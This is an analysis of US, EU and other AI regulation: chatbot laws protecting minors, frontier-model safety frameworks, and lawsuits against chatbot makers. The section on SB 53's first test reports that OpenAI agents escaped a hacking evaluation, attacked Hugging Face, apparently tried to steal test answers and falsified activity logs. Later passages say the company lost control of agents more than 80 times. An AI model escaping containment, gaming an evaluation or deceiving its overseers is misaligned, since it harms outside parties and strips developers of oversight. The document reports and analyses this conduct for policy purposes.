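Colorado's law, signed on 29 May 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers publicly available AI systems that primarily simulate human conversation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Operators must estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. They may not offer known minors points or rewards for engagement, and must take technically feasible measures to prevent sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. The law also requires a suicide protocol and annual reports to the attorney general. A fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026) budgets no additional state money or staff for the law in the first two years, so enforcement may not be very active.

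Each of these laws may cover more than the apps that companies market as friends. California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by whether it gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users and talks sympathetically about a break-up could meet that test, even if most people use it for spreadsheets. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that a business chatbot could be covered if people could also use it for companionship.

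New York's definition is broader still. It covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and provides "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not it can meet anyone's social needs. Systems that a business uses internally are exempt, but a customer-service bot or research tool is exempt only if it "is unable to respond" on other subjects. An airline's booking assistant that will also discuss a passenger's divorce is therefore probably covered. Many such assistants run on general models, which users can often steer away from the intended subject, so a company that wants the exemption may have trouble keeping it.

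This breadth was probably deliberate. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from an advocacy group that supported the bill, describes its subject as "advanced chatbots used by children". It also says the sponsors wrote the bill with New York's attorney general, whose office will enforce it. No court has yet ruled on whether general assistants are covered, but their operators would take a considerable risk by assuming they are not.

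### One conversation under both laws

Suppose that in late 2027 a 15-year-old girl opens a general-purpose assistant on her phone, and that both states' laws cover it. In California, the app requests her age bracket from the operating system and receives one that identifies her as a child. In New York, the operator must withhold the twelve features unless an acceptable check shows that she is an adult, so it does not need to establish that she is 15.

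Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that school has been awful. In California, the chatbot must already have told her, in language suited to her age, that it is an AI, and it must repeat this periodically. It can sympathise, but the operator must take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming a special understanding of her. In New York, it can respond to what she said about school, but replying "I feel sad for you" would suggest that it has human emotions, and asking about her feelings towards her parents may go beyond a direct response.

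She then writes that she has been cutting herself. California requires prompt support within the app and a clear referral to a crisis service. S9051B forbids the chatbot to encourage self-harm or discourage her from seeking help, but it does not require a referral. An earlier New York law, in force since 5 November 2025, does require AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct users to crisis services, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*.

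New York's newer law could weaken its earlier one. As Brinsa notes, the earlier law treats unsolicited emotional questions as one of the traits that define an AI companion. A chatbot that stops asking them to comply with the newer law could arguably fall outside the earlier one, which would free its operator from the duty to refer users in crisis to help. No sensible operator would drop crisis referrals for that reason, but lawmakers have left unnecessary doubt about the most important safeguard.

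If she says she will hurt herself tonight, and the Californian operator judges the threat credible and imminent, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to hers, and tell her it is doing so, or give her a quick way to connect directly to a crisis helpline. It may do both, but it can't notify the parent if that would risk serious harm to her. S9051B has no equivalent requirement.

The conversation might also reach California's one-hour limit at this point. The limit has no express exception for a child in crisis, so the operator should keep the helpline on the screen after the cut-off.

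The laws differ most when she returns the next day and asks for help with an essay. California turns off memory by default for children but still allows the chatbot to use information necessary for a child's safety, so it can consider what she disclosed. New York bars the chatbot from using information about her mental health from any previous session, with no exception for safety, so it may have to respond as if she had never mentioned self-harm.

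### Evidence that the features work

Surveys help explain why legislators acted. Common Sense Media found that 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). The article also cites a study by the research organisation RAND, in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought advice or help from chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. These figures show that many young people are exposed to the risks, but they do not show that a reminder or a referral would protect them.

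SB 243 and SB 1119 cite no research for the three-hour reminder, the one-hour session limit or the two-hour daily limit. The reminders had been in effect for less than nine months when California decided to replace them. The daily limit covers only chatbots under one operator's control, so a child who has used up two hours with one company can open another company's chatbot.

SB 243 may slightly improve the evidence on crisis referrals. It requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods". The law firm ZwillGen takes this to mean that simple keyword filters will probably not be enough. From July 2027, operators must also report how many referrals they issued in the previous year. That count will not show whether anyone called the helpline, and a higher number could mean that more users were in distress, that detection had improved or that the chatbot was raising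 more false alarms.

Age estimation wrongly classes some minors as adults and some adults as minors, and none of the three states sets a maximum rate for either error. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. If its method misclassifies 10% of the minors and 5% of the adults, 10,000 minors get the adult version and 45,000 adults get the children's version. The company could identify more of the minors by treating borderline cases as children, but it would then restrict more adults.

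California's audits should eventually produce better evidence, because auditors must document how operators tested their protections. But most of that evidence will stay in confidential reports, and the first reports on existing chatbots may not arrive until the end of 2028.

### Objections and replies

An operator cannot identify the children without also checking adults, who may not want to prove their age before asking a question. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo by the Business Council, a New York business group, on an earlier version of the bill, also called the age checks inconsistent with a definition of "minor" that depends on the operator's actual knowledge. New York's rules on deletion and identification answer part of the privacy objection by limiting the information the operator holds, but a user who stays anonymous to the operator may still have to show a document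 to another company. California's age signal spares most users that step, but it can be wrong if a family shares a tablet.

Parental notification raises a different privacy problem. California's emergency notice requirement has an exception for cases where telling a parent would endanger the child. But a separate section requires an operator that knows of serious self-harm to notify a parent "if practicable", and it doesn't repeat the exception. A court could read the exception into that section, but a child endangered by a parent should not have to depend on a court doing so.

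The free-speech objection is mostly about New York's law. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the law's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa cites her organisation's example of a child who confides in a chatbot and is told that it is proud of her. A regulator could treat that reply as kindness or as flattery.

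The attorney general can clarify such terms by regulation, and if a court strikes down one provision, the rest can survive. The bans on opinions and flattery look the most vulnerable because they cover a lot of harmless speech. The bans on sexual material and on facilitating suicide would be much harder to attack.

Critics also fear that children will lose useful help. In 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill, AB 1064, because he did not want to "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for minors, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. He promised to work on a replacement. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a trade group, objected to New York's bill on the grounds that a 16-year-old researching a school project needs a wider range of material than a 7-year-old. It proposed protecting only children under 13. In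 a later submission, *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, Sepe (2026) added that vague definitions would discourage companies from offering young people beneficial AI.

In the Future of Privacy Forum's best example, a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The twelve-hour rule may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child. This is a serious defect, but a safety exception like California's would largely fix it.

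Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in New York's Assembly, defended it mainly by citing deaths such as Adam Raine's. He said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* that lawmakers could no longer tell parents "we are not taking the safety of their children seriously". Such deaths are a strong reason to forbid chatbots to encourage suicide, but they do not justify every item on the list.

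California's text better addresses the objection about lost help. It allows more use of memory from the age of 16, forbids only praise that is excessive for the context, and protects age-appropriate information about abuse and bullying. But an operator that excludes children altogether avoids the risk assessments, the prescribed features and the audits. It only has to meet the age duty and publish a description of how it does so. For a company with few young users, exclusion may be the cheapest way to comply, which would produce the result Newsom said he wanted to avoid.

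Smaller companies also worry about cost. The American Innovators Network complained that the bill would burden start-ups disproportionately, according to a California Assembly analysis. The audit exemption until 2032 helps them considerably, but they must still build the features.

### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a chatbot law. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, describes the states as acting in place of the federal government. Metaverse Law's *Eyes on AI Chatbots* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal bills, based on the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker. Any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

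President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but more of them are likely to act before Congress does. Gluck told Levy that other states could adopt California's or New York's approach after their legislatures reconvene in 2027. If some states copy California and others copy New York, a company that operates nationally may have to follow the strictest rule on each point or build different versions for different states. To satisfy both approaches with one product, it would sometimes have to give up features that California allows, such as remembering yesterday's conversation for a child's safety.

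## Frontier developers: published safety plans instead of prescribed safeguards

Chatbot laws specify what a company's product must do. For the most capable general-purpose models, lawmakers in the EU, California, New York and Illinois have mostly let developers choose their own safeguards, but developers must write a plan for managing severe risks and follow it. California's law, for example, covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evaded control. Because the law is limited to such incidents, a plan can comply without addressing fake nudes or distressed teenagers.

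### Europe's duties for the largest models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its provider must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

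The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A provider that has not signed must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Under the safety chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. For each risk, the company evaluates the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The chapter gives examples of mitigations for the company to choose from, such as filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving vetted users access first.

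The company also decides how much risk is acceptable. It must define tiers of risk in advance, justify them, allow a safety margin and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Companies promised in Seoul not to release a model above their own threshold, and that promise has thus become part of a recognised way to comply with the law. Independent evaluators must usually take part, and the Commission's AI Office receives a report on each model around the time of release but does not have to approve the model first.

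The Commission can nevertheless overrule the company. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model itself, demand mitigations if it finds a serious and substantiated concern, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore take a model off the market because its safeguards are too weak, but it would have to build a case first, and by then many people would probably be using the model.

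### California's SB 53

California has no equivalent power. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing their approach to ten matters. They include:

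- the thresholds that mark a model as potentially catastrophic
- the mitigations the developer applies, and how it reviews them before release
- its use of outside assessors
- security against theft of the model
- risks from using the model inside the company, including a model that gets round oversight

The law does not require any particular answer under these headings. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could apparently write that it uses no outside assessors and still have a valid framework.

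A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

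Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 53 lets the state penalize a developer for a missing document, a false statement or a broken commitment, but not block a release because the developer's commitments are too weak.

### New York and Illinois

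New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's model but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can make rules, which may let New York tighten the duties without another legislative vote. The office and the attorney general share enforcement, as the law firm Davis Polk explains.

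Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect at the same time as New York's, but the audits start in January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two states. The step is limited because the auditor confirms that companies comply "with their own standards", as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) puts it, so a company that faithfully follows a poor plan could still get a clean report.

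| Law | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Required outside check | Can a regulator stop a release over weak safeguards? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The provider, but the Commission can overrule it | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Yes, by restricting or recalling the model | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | The developer | None | No | $1 million per violation |
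| New York RAISE Act | The developer | None | Apparently not | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Annual audit from 2028 | Apparently not | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### The cyberattack that SB 53 did not cover

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026. According to Arnold and Llerena, two legal researchers, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, and had switched off the classifiers that block hacking in its products. Agents running on the models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. The agents were apparently trying to steal the answers to the hacking test.

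Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, bodily injury or catastrophic damage. No one was hurt, and the theft of test answers fell short of the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage.

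The fourth definition makes Snow's conclusion less certain. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that the agents falsified parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed this evaluation to elicit hacking. A stricter official could have argued that the company had to report the incident.

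OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigate it. It limited their inquiry to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to judge how well its safeguards had worked. In August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state's advisers were still recommending wider incident reporting in November, so the gap seems to have remained.

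There is little public evidence about compliance with the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The most specific accusation came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework required, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those protections only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. A company that writes its own rule has an advantage in disputes over its meaning. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed.

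When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, it relied on older, more general laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its monitoring. It also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

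The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways. The request for binding orders matters far more, because California may use a general consumer-protection law to make OpenAI change its practices, something SB 53 gives it no direct power to do.

### How stricter proposals shrank

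SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Large technology companies, including OpenAI, opposed it, and eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

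Wiener's second bill dropped the shutdown and audit requirements. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying weakened this bill too. Wiener now believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is not a neutral judge, but the text of SB 1047 partly supports him. Its reportable incidents included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is much less clear whether the audits and shutdown controls would have prevented the attack.

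The RAISE Act appears to have lost its strictest provision, a bar on deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, between the legislature's vote in June 2025 and the final version in March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's text has no such bar. The law firm Morrison Foerster found the core transparency duties largely intact.

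India briefly went further than either state. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Founders and investors protested, and the minister said the rule was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry withdrew the permission requirement and asked for warning labels instead. The original rule was an advisory with doubtful legal force, so the episode shows how quickly a licensing idea can meet resistance more than it shows how licensing would work.

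Australia took longer to back away from compulsory safeguards. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for advanced general-purpose models, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, urged the government to pause the proposal until it had checked whether existing laws were enough. That December the government dropped the proposal in its National AI Plan, choosing to rely on existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

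The EU has delayed but not abandoned its duties for high-risk AI systems. These duties cover areas including risk management, human oversight and accuracy, and are closer to prescribed safeguards than anything in SB 53. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties by 16 months for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and by a year for AI built into products such as medical devices. The main official reason was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. That is a fair reason for a delay, but it also shows how hard it is for a legislature to prescribe safeguards before there is agreement on how to specify them.

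### Washington against the states

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that these laws interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulation or violate the First Amendment, according to an article republished by Mondaq. The order's effect depends on whether the administration wins such cases or persuades Congress to act.

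A year later, the order has done little to hold back this kind of law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and finalised it in March. Illinois followed in July. In September California passed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which from 2029 will bar unregistered auditors from carrying out covered AI audits. The three frontier laws remain on the books. The order may have encouraged New York to adopt California's milder wording, but companies were already lobbying for that.

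Congress could do much more, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January, which makes Congress less likely to override the state laws without replacing them. A strong national law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house, and his administration has so far preferred self-regulation. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting in October to adopt a voluntary safety framework Trump had laid out.

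### The argument over plans

Supporters of plan-based laws argue that governments know too little to prescribe safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, points out that developers hold much of the relevant expertise, and that AI changes quickly enough to make a premature rule useless or harmful. A law that makes developers disclose their methods and evidence also gives lawmakers something to base later rules on. The report favours this approach only if public bodies can verify what companies tell them, and it accepts that SB 53 should not be the final legislation on the subject.

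The Hugging Face attack partly supports the case for published plans over prescribed safeguards. A legislature listing safeguards in 2025 would probably have required filters on public products, which were irrelevant to the attack because OpenAI had turned them off for a test. SB 53, by contrast, required a plan for risks from internal use. Published plans also let outsiders catch a company breaking its commitments, as the Midas Project tried to do.

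The obvious objection is that the regulated company sets its own standard and can later lower it. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, which assesses leading AI companies, has warned that many of them are quietly retreating from safety commitments, according to KQED. Because companies can be fined for breaking their own plans, a careful company with a demanding plan runs a greater risk than a careless rival whose plan is easy to follow. The law may therefore reward vague plans, at least where customers and the press aren't paying attention.

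The checking is also weak. CalMatters (2025) reported that incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests and that the versions legislators see may have trade secrets removed. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with material already public. Routine verification from published documents is unlikely to reveal much if the attorney general of OpenAI's home state struggles to get the facts during an investigation.

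On balance, the case for letting developers choose their methods is stronger than the case for letting them choose how much risk is acceptable. Their engineers may know best how to contain a model during a test, but they shouldn't decide alone how much danger an outside company such as Hugging Face has to accept. A government can set the acceptable level of risk and let developers choose how to meet it, provided it has enough expertise to tell whether they have, which few governments yet do.

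Newsom has moved some way towards this view. In September he ordered state agencies to draft proposals for outside evaluators and a "kill switch", reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the resulting recommendations. Under them, the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training as well as after release. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. OpenAI, which fought SB 1047, now wants mandatory national standards too. But the Californian proposals still need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

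## Courts: when a missing safeguard makes a product defective

A court can impose a safeguard that no statute requires. If a jury decides that a chatbot should have detected suicidal users, its developer must pay for the harm, and rival companies have a reason to add detection before they are sued. Plaintiffs have brought at least 20 suits of roughly this kind against OpenAI alone. None appears to have reached a verdict, and the best-known case against another company ended in a settlement.

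### Negligence and the Hand formula

A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care and so causes them harm. A disputed formula for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner should have kept someone aboard it in New York Harbor. He reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm times the resulting loss (B < P × L). For a safeguard, it makes sense to read P as the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability of harm, because leaving it out does not cause harm that it would have failed to prevent.

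Suppose a chatbot has 5 million users, and each year ten of them die by suicide after conversations that showed warning signs. A detector that ends such conversations and connects the user to a crisis line would save three of the ten. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected loss the detector would prevent (P × L) is (3 ÷ 5,000,000) × $10 million, or $6 per user per year. Running the detector costs $4 million a year, or 80 cents per user.

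The detector also ends conversations with novelists, nurses and people who are joking. Suppose each of these mistakes costs $5 in lost help and annoyance. A gentler version, which shows a helpline number and lets the conversation continue, saves only two people, but each of its false alarms costs 50 cents.

| Version of the detector | False alarms a year | P × L per user | B per user | Does the formula require it? |
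|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the conversation; wrongly flags 1 message in 1,000 | 1 million | $6.00 | $1.80 | Yes |
| Ends the conversation; wrongly flags 1 message in 100 | 10 million | $6.00 | $10.80 | No |
| Shows a helpline; wrongly flags 1 message in 100 | 10 million | $4.00 | $1.80 | Yes |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company can't defend having no safeguard by proving that one version would have been too disruptive. The result also depends heavily on P, which outsiders rarely know. The best evidence is usually in the company's logs, which a lawsuit can force it to hand over.

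In theory, liability makes companies spend on precautions until another dollar spent would prevent only a dollar of harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that this result assumes perfect information, rational companies and courts that work properly. Real companies may be overconfident or racing for market share, and some are too poor to pay the damages.

### Defective designs and missing radios

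Strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so the plaintiff does not have to prove that the company was careless, as in a negligence case. California's courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in a foreseeable way. Under the second, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test resembles the Hand formula, except that the company has the burden of proof.

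Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible version of the product that would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. California does not require one, but its juries can consider whether a safer design was available. Once a competitor ships a safeguard, the plaintiff can point to a working example, and the company will struggle to argue that the safeguard was impossible or that users would not tolerate it.

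A company's own products can also provide the example of a safer design. In her suit over her son's fatal overdose, Leila Turner-Scott alleges that earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused questions about drug use, while GPT-4o gave him more direct guidance, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose*. In California, an age check that a provider adds after a death could also become evidence that the earlier product was defective, because the state allows evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases, though not as proof of negligence.

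Companies sometimes reply that nobody else in the industry had the safeguard either. Hand rejected that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, and the court found that they would have taken shelter if they had received the weather forecast. Only one line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owners had not ignored a general custom, but Hand still held them responsible. He wrote that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that "courts must in the end say what is required".

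A court can therefore require a safeguard before an industry adopts it. The radio was an easy case because it was cheap and reliable, with almost no false alarms. A plaintiff who wants a court to require an untested detector has a harder job. A statutory duty, such as those in Adam's Law, may help because breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence in California.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

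Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide at 14 after long conversations with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the app lacked age checks and ways to report problems, and that nobody had warned her of its dangers.

Character Technologies asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. One of its arguments, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, was that strict product liability does not apply to software. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app itself, such as the missing age checks, and not from its ideas or expressions. She also found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable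 risk that the defendants could control.

Garcia also alleged that Google had helped build the underlying model and integrate it into the app, and the judge allowed her to proceed against Google as the maker of a component. If a model's developer can be liable for a defect in someone else's app, it has a reason to require safeguards from the companies that use its model.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he sees no real distinction between an app's defects and its content, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. His criticism is persuasive for chatbots that flatter or claim to be human, but less so for a missing reporting button, which a company could add without changing any conversation. Goldman also fears that component liability would stop developers from letting others build on their models.

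In ruling on the motion to dismiss, the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that the companies also settled with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents did not disclose any terms. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review the ruling in Garcia's case.

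### Raine and the other cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son died. They say ChatGPT described methods of suicide and discouraged him from turning to his family. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no one intervened and the conversations continued. If that is true, OpenAI could already detect the danger, and the missing safeguard was a response to it. OpenAI would already have paid much of the safeguard's cost, which makes the omission harder to defend under the Hand formula.

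The parents rely partly on the consumer-expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Besides money, they seek a court order requiring OpenAI to verify ages, end conversations about self-harm, refuse requests for suicide methods and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. If granted in full, the order would impose a fuller set of safeguards than SB 243 does.

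In February 2026 a California judge ordered that Raine's case be coordinated with eleven others under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). The order paused all twelve until a judge was assigned to manage them. Raine's father had opposed the move, perhaps because his case was older and he had little to gain from waiting for the newer ones.

Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs argued in their request for coordination that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing or guardrails. They also objected to existing features, including its memory for intimate details, human mannerisms, tendency to affirm users' emotions and constant availability. These features are harder to challenge than a missing hotline because many users value them. OpenAI can therefore claim larger benefits when a jury weighs the design, and the alternative might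 be a product that people like less.

In one of the coordinated cases, the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, blame the change to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Another comes from the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. The estate says ChatGPT validated his paranoid delusions about her, Fortune (2025) reported. Adams was not the user, so her case tests whether a provider owes a duty of care to people who did not use its product.

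Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that case in favour of the state case about Adams, because he had substantial doubt that the state case would resolve every issue. The state case centres on the killing and the federal one on the suicide, according to the Daily Journal (2026). The ruling was procedural and leaves the two courts free to reach different conclusions about the same chatbot and much the same conversations.

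In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose philosophical conversations with ChatGPT allegedly persuaded him that death was freedom. His family says the safeguards were insufficient and that ChatGPT raised these subjects unprompted. A filter for requests about suicide methods would not necessarily catch such a conversation. In another October suit, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the epilepsy medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. That case concerns a different safeguard, a limit on medical advice, so OpenAI would learn little from losing to one of these families about what it owes the other.

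### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the companies cannot prevent their systems from causing catastrophic harm, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They ask for a halt instead of a particular filter because they contend that adequate safeguards do not exist yet.

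It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. It calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- using AI to build ever more capable versions of itself
- trying to create AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence in general
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
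- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their makers may be unable to contain

The complaint quotes warnings from executives, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Such statements help to show that the danger was foreseeable, but not that building the models is unlawful.

The nonprofits also have to show that they are entitled to sue. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet that requirement if it diverted resources to counter the practice, and the nonprofits may argue that they did. Even if they can sue, a judge may hesitate to halt an entire industry when the state legislature has just chosen to regulate it through published plans. No court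 had ruled on the suit when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day.

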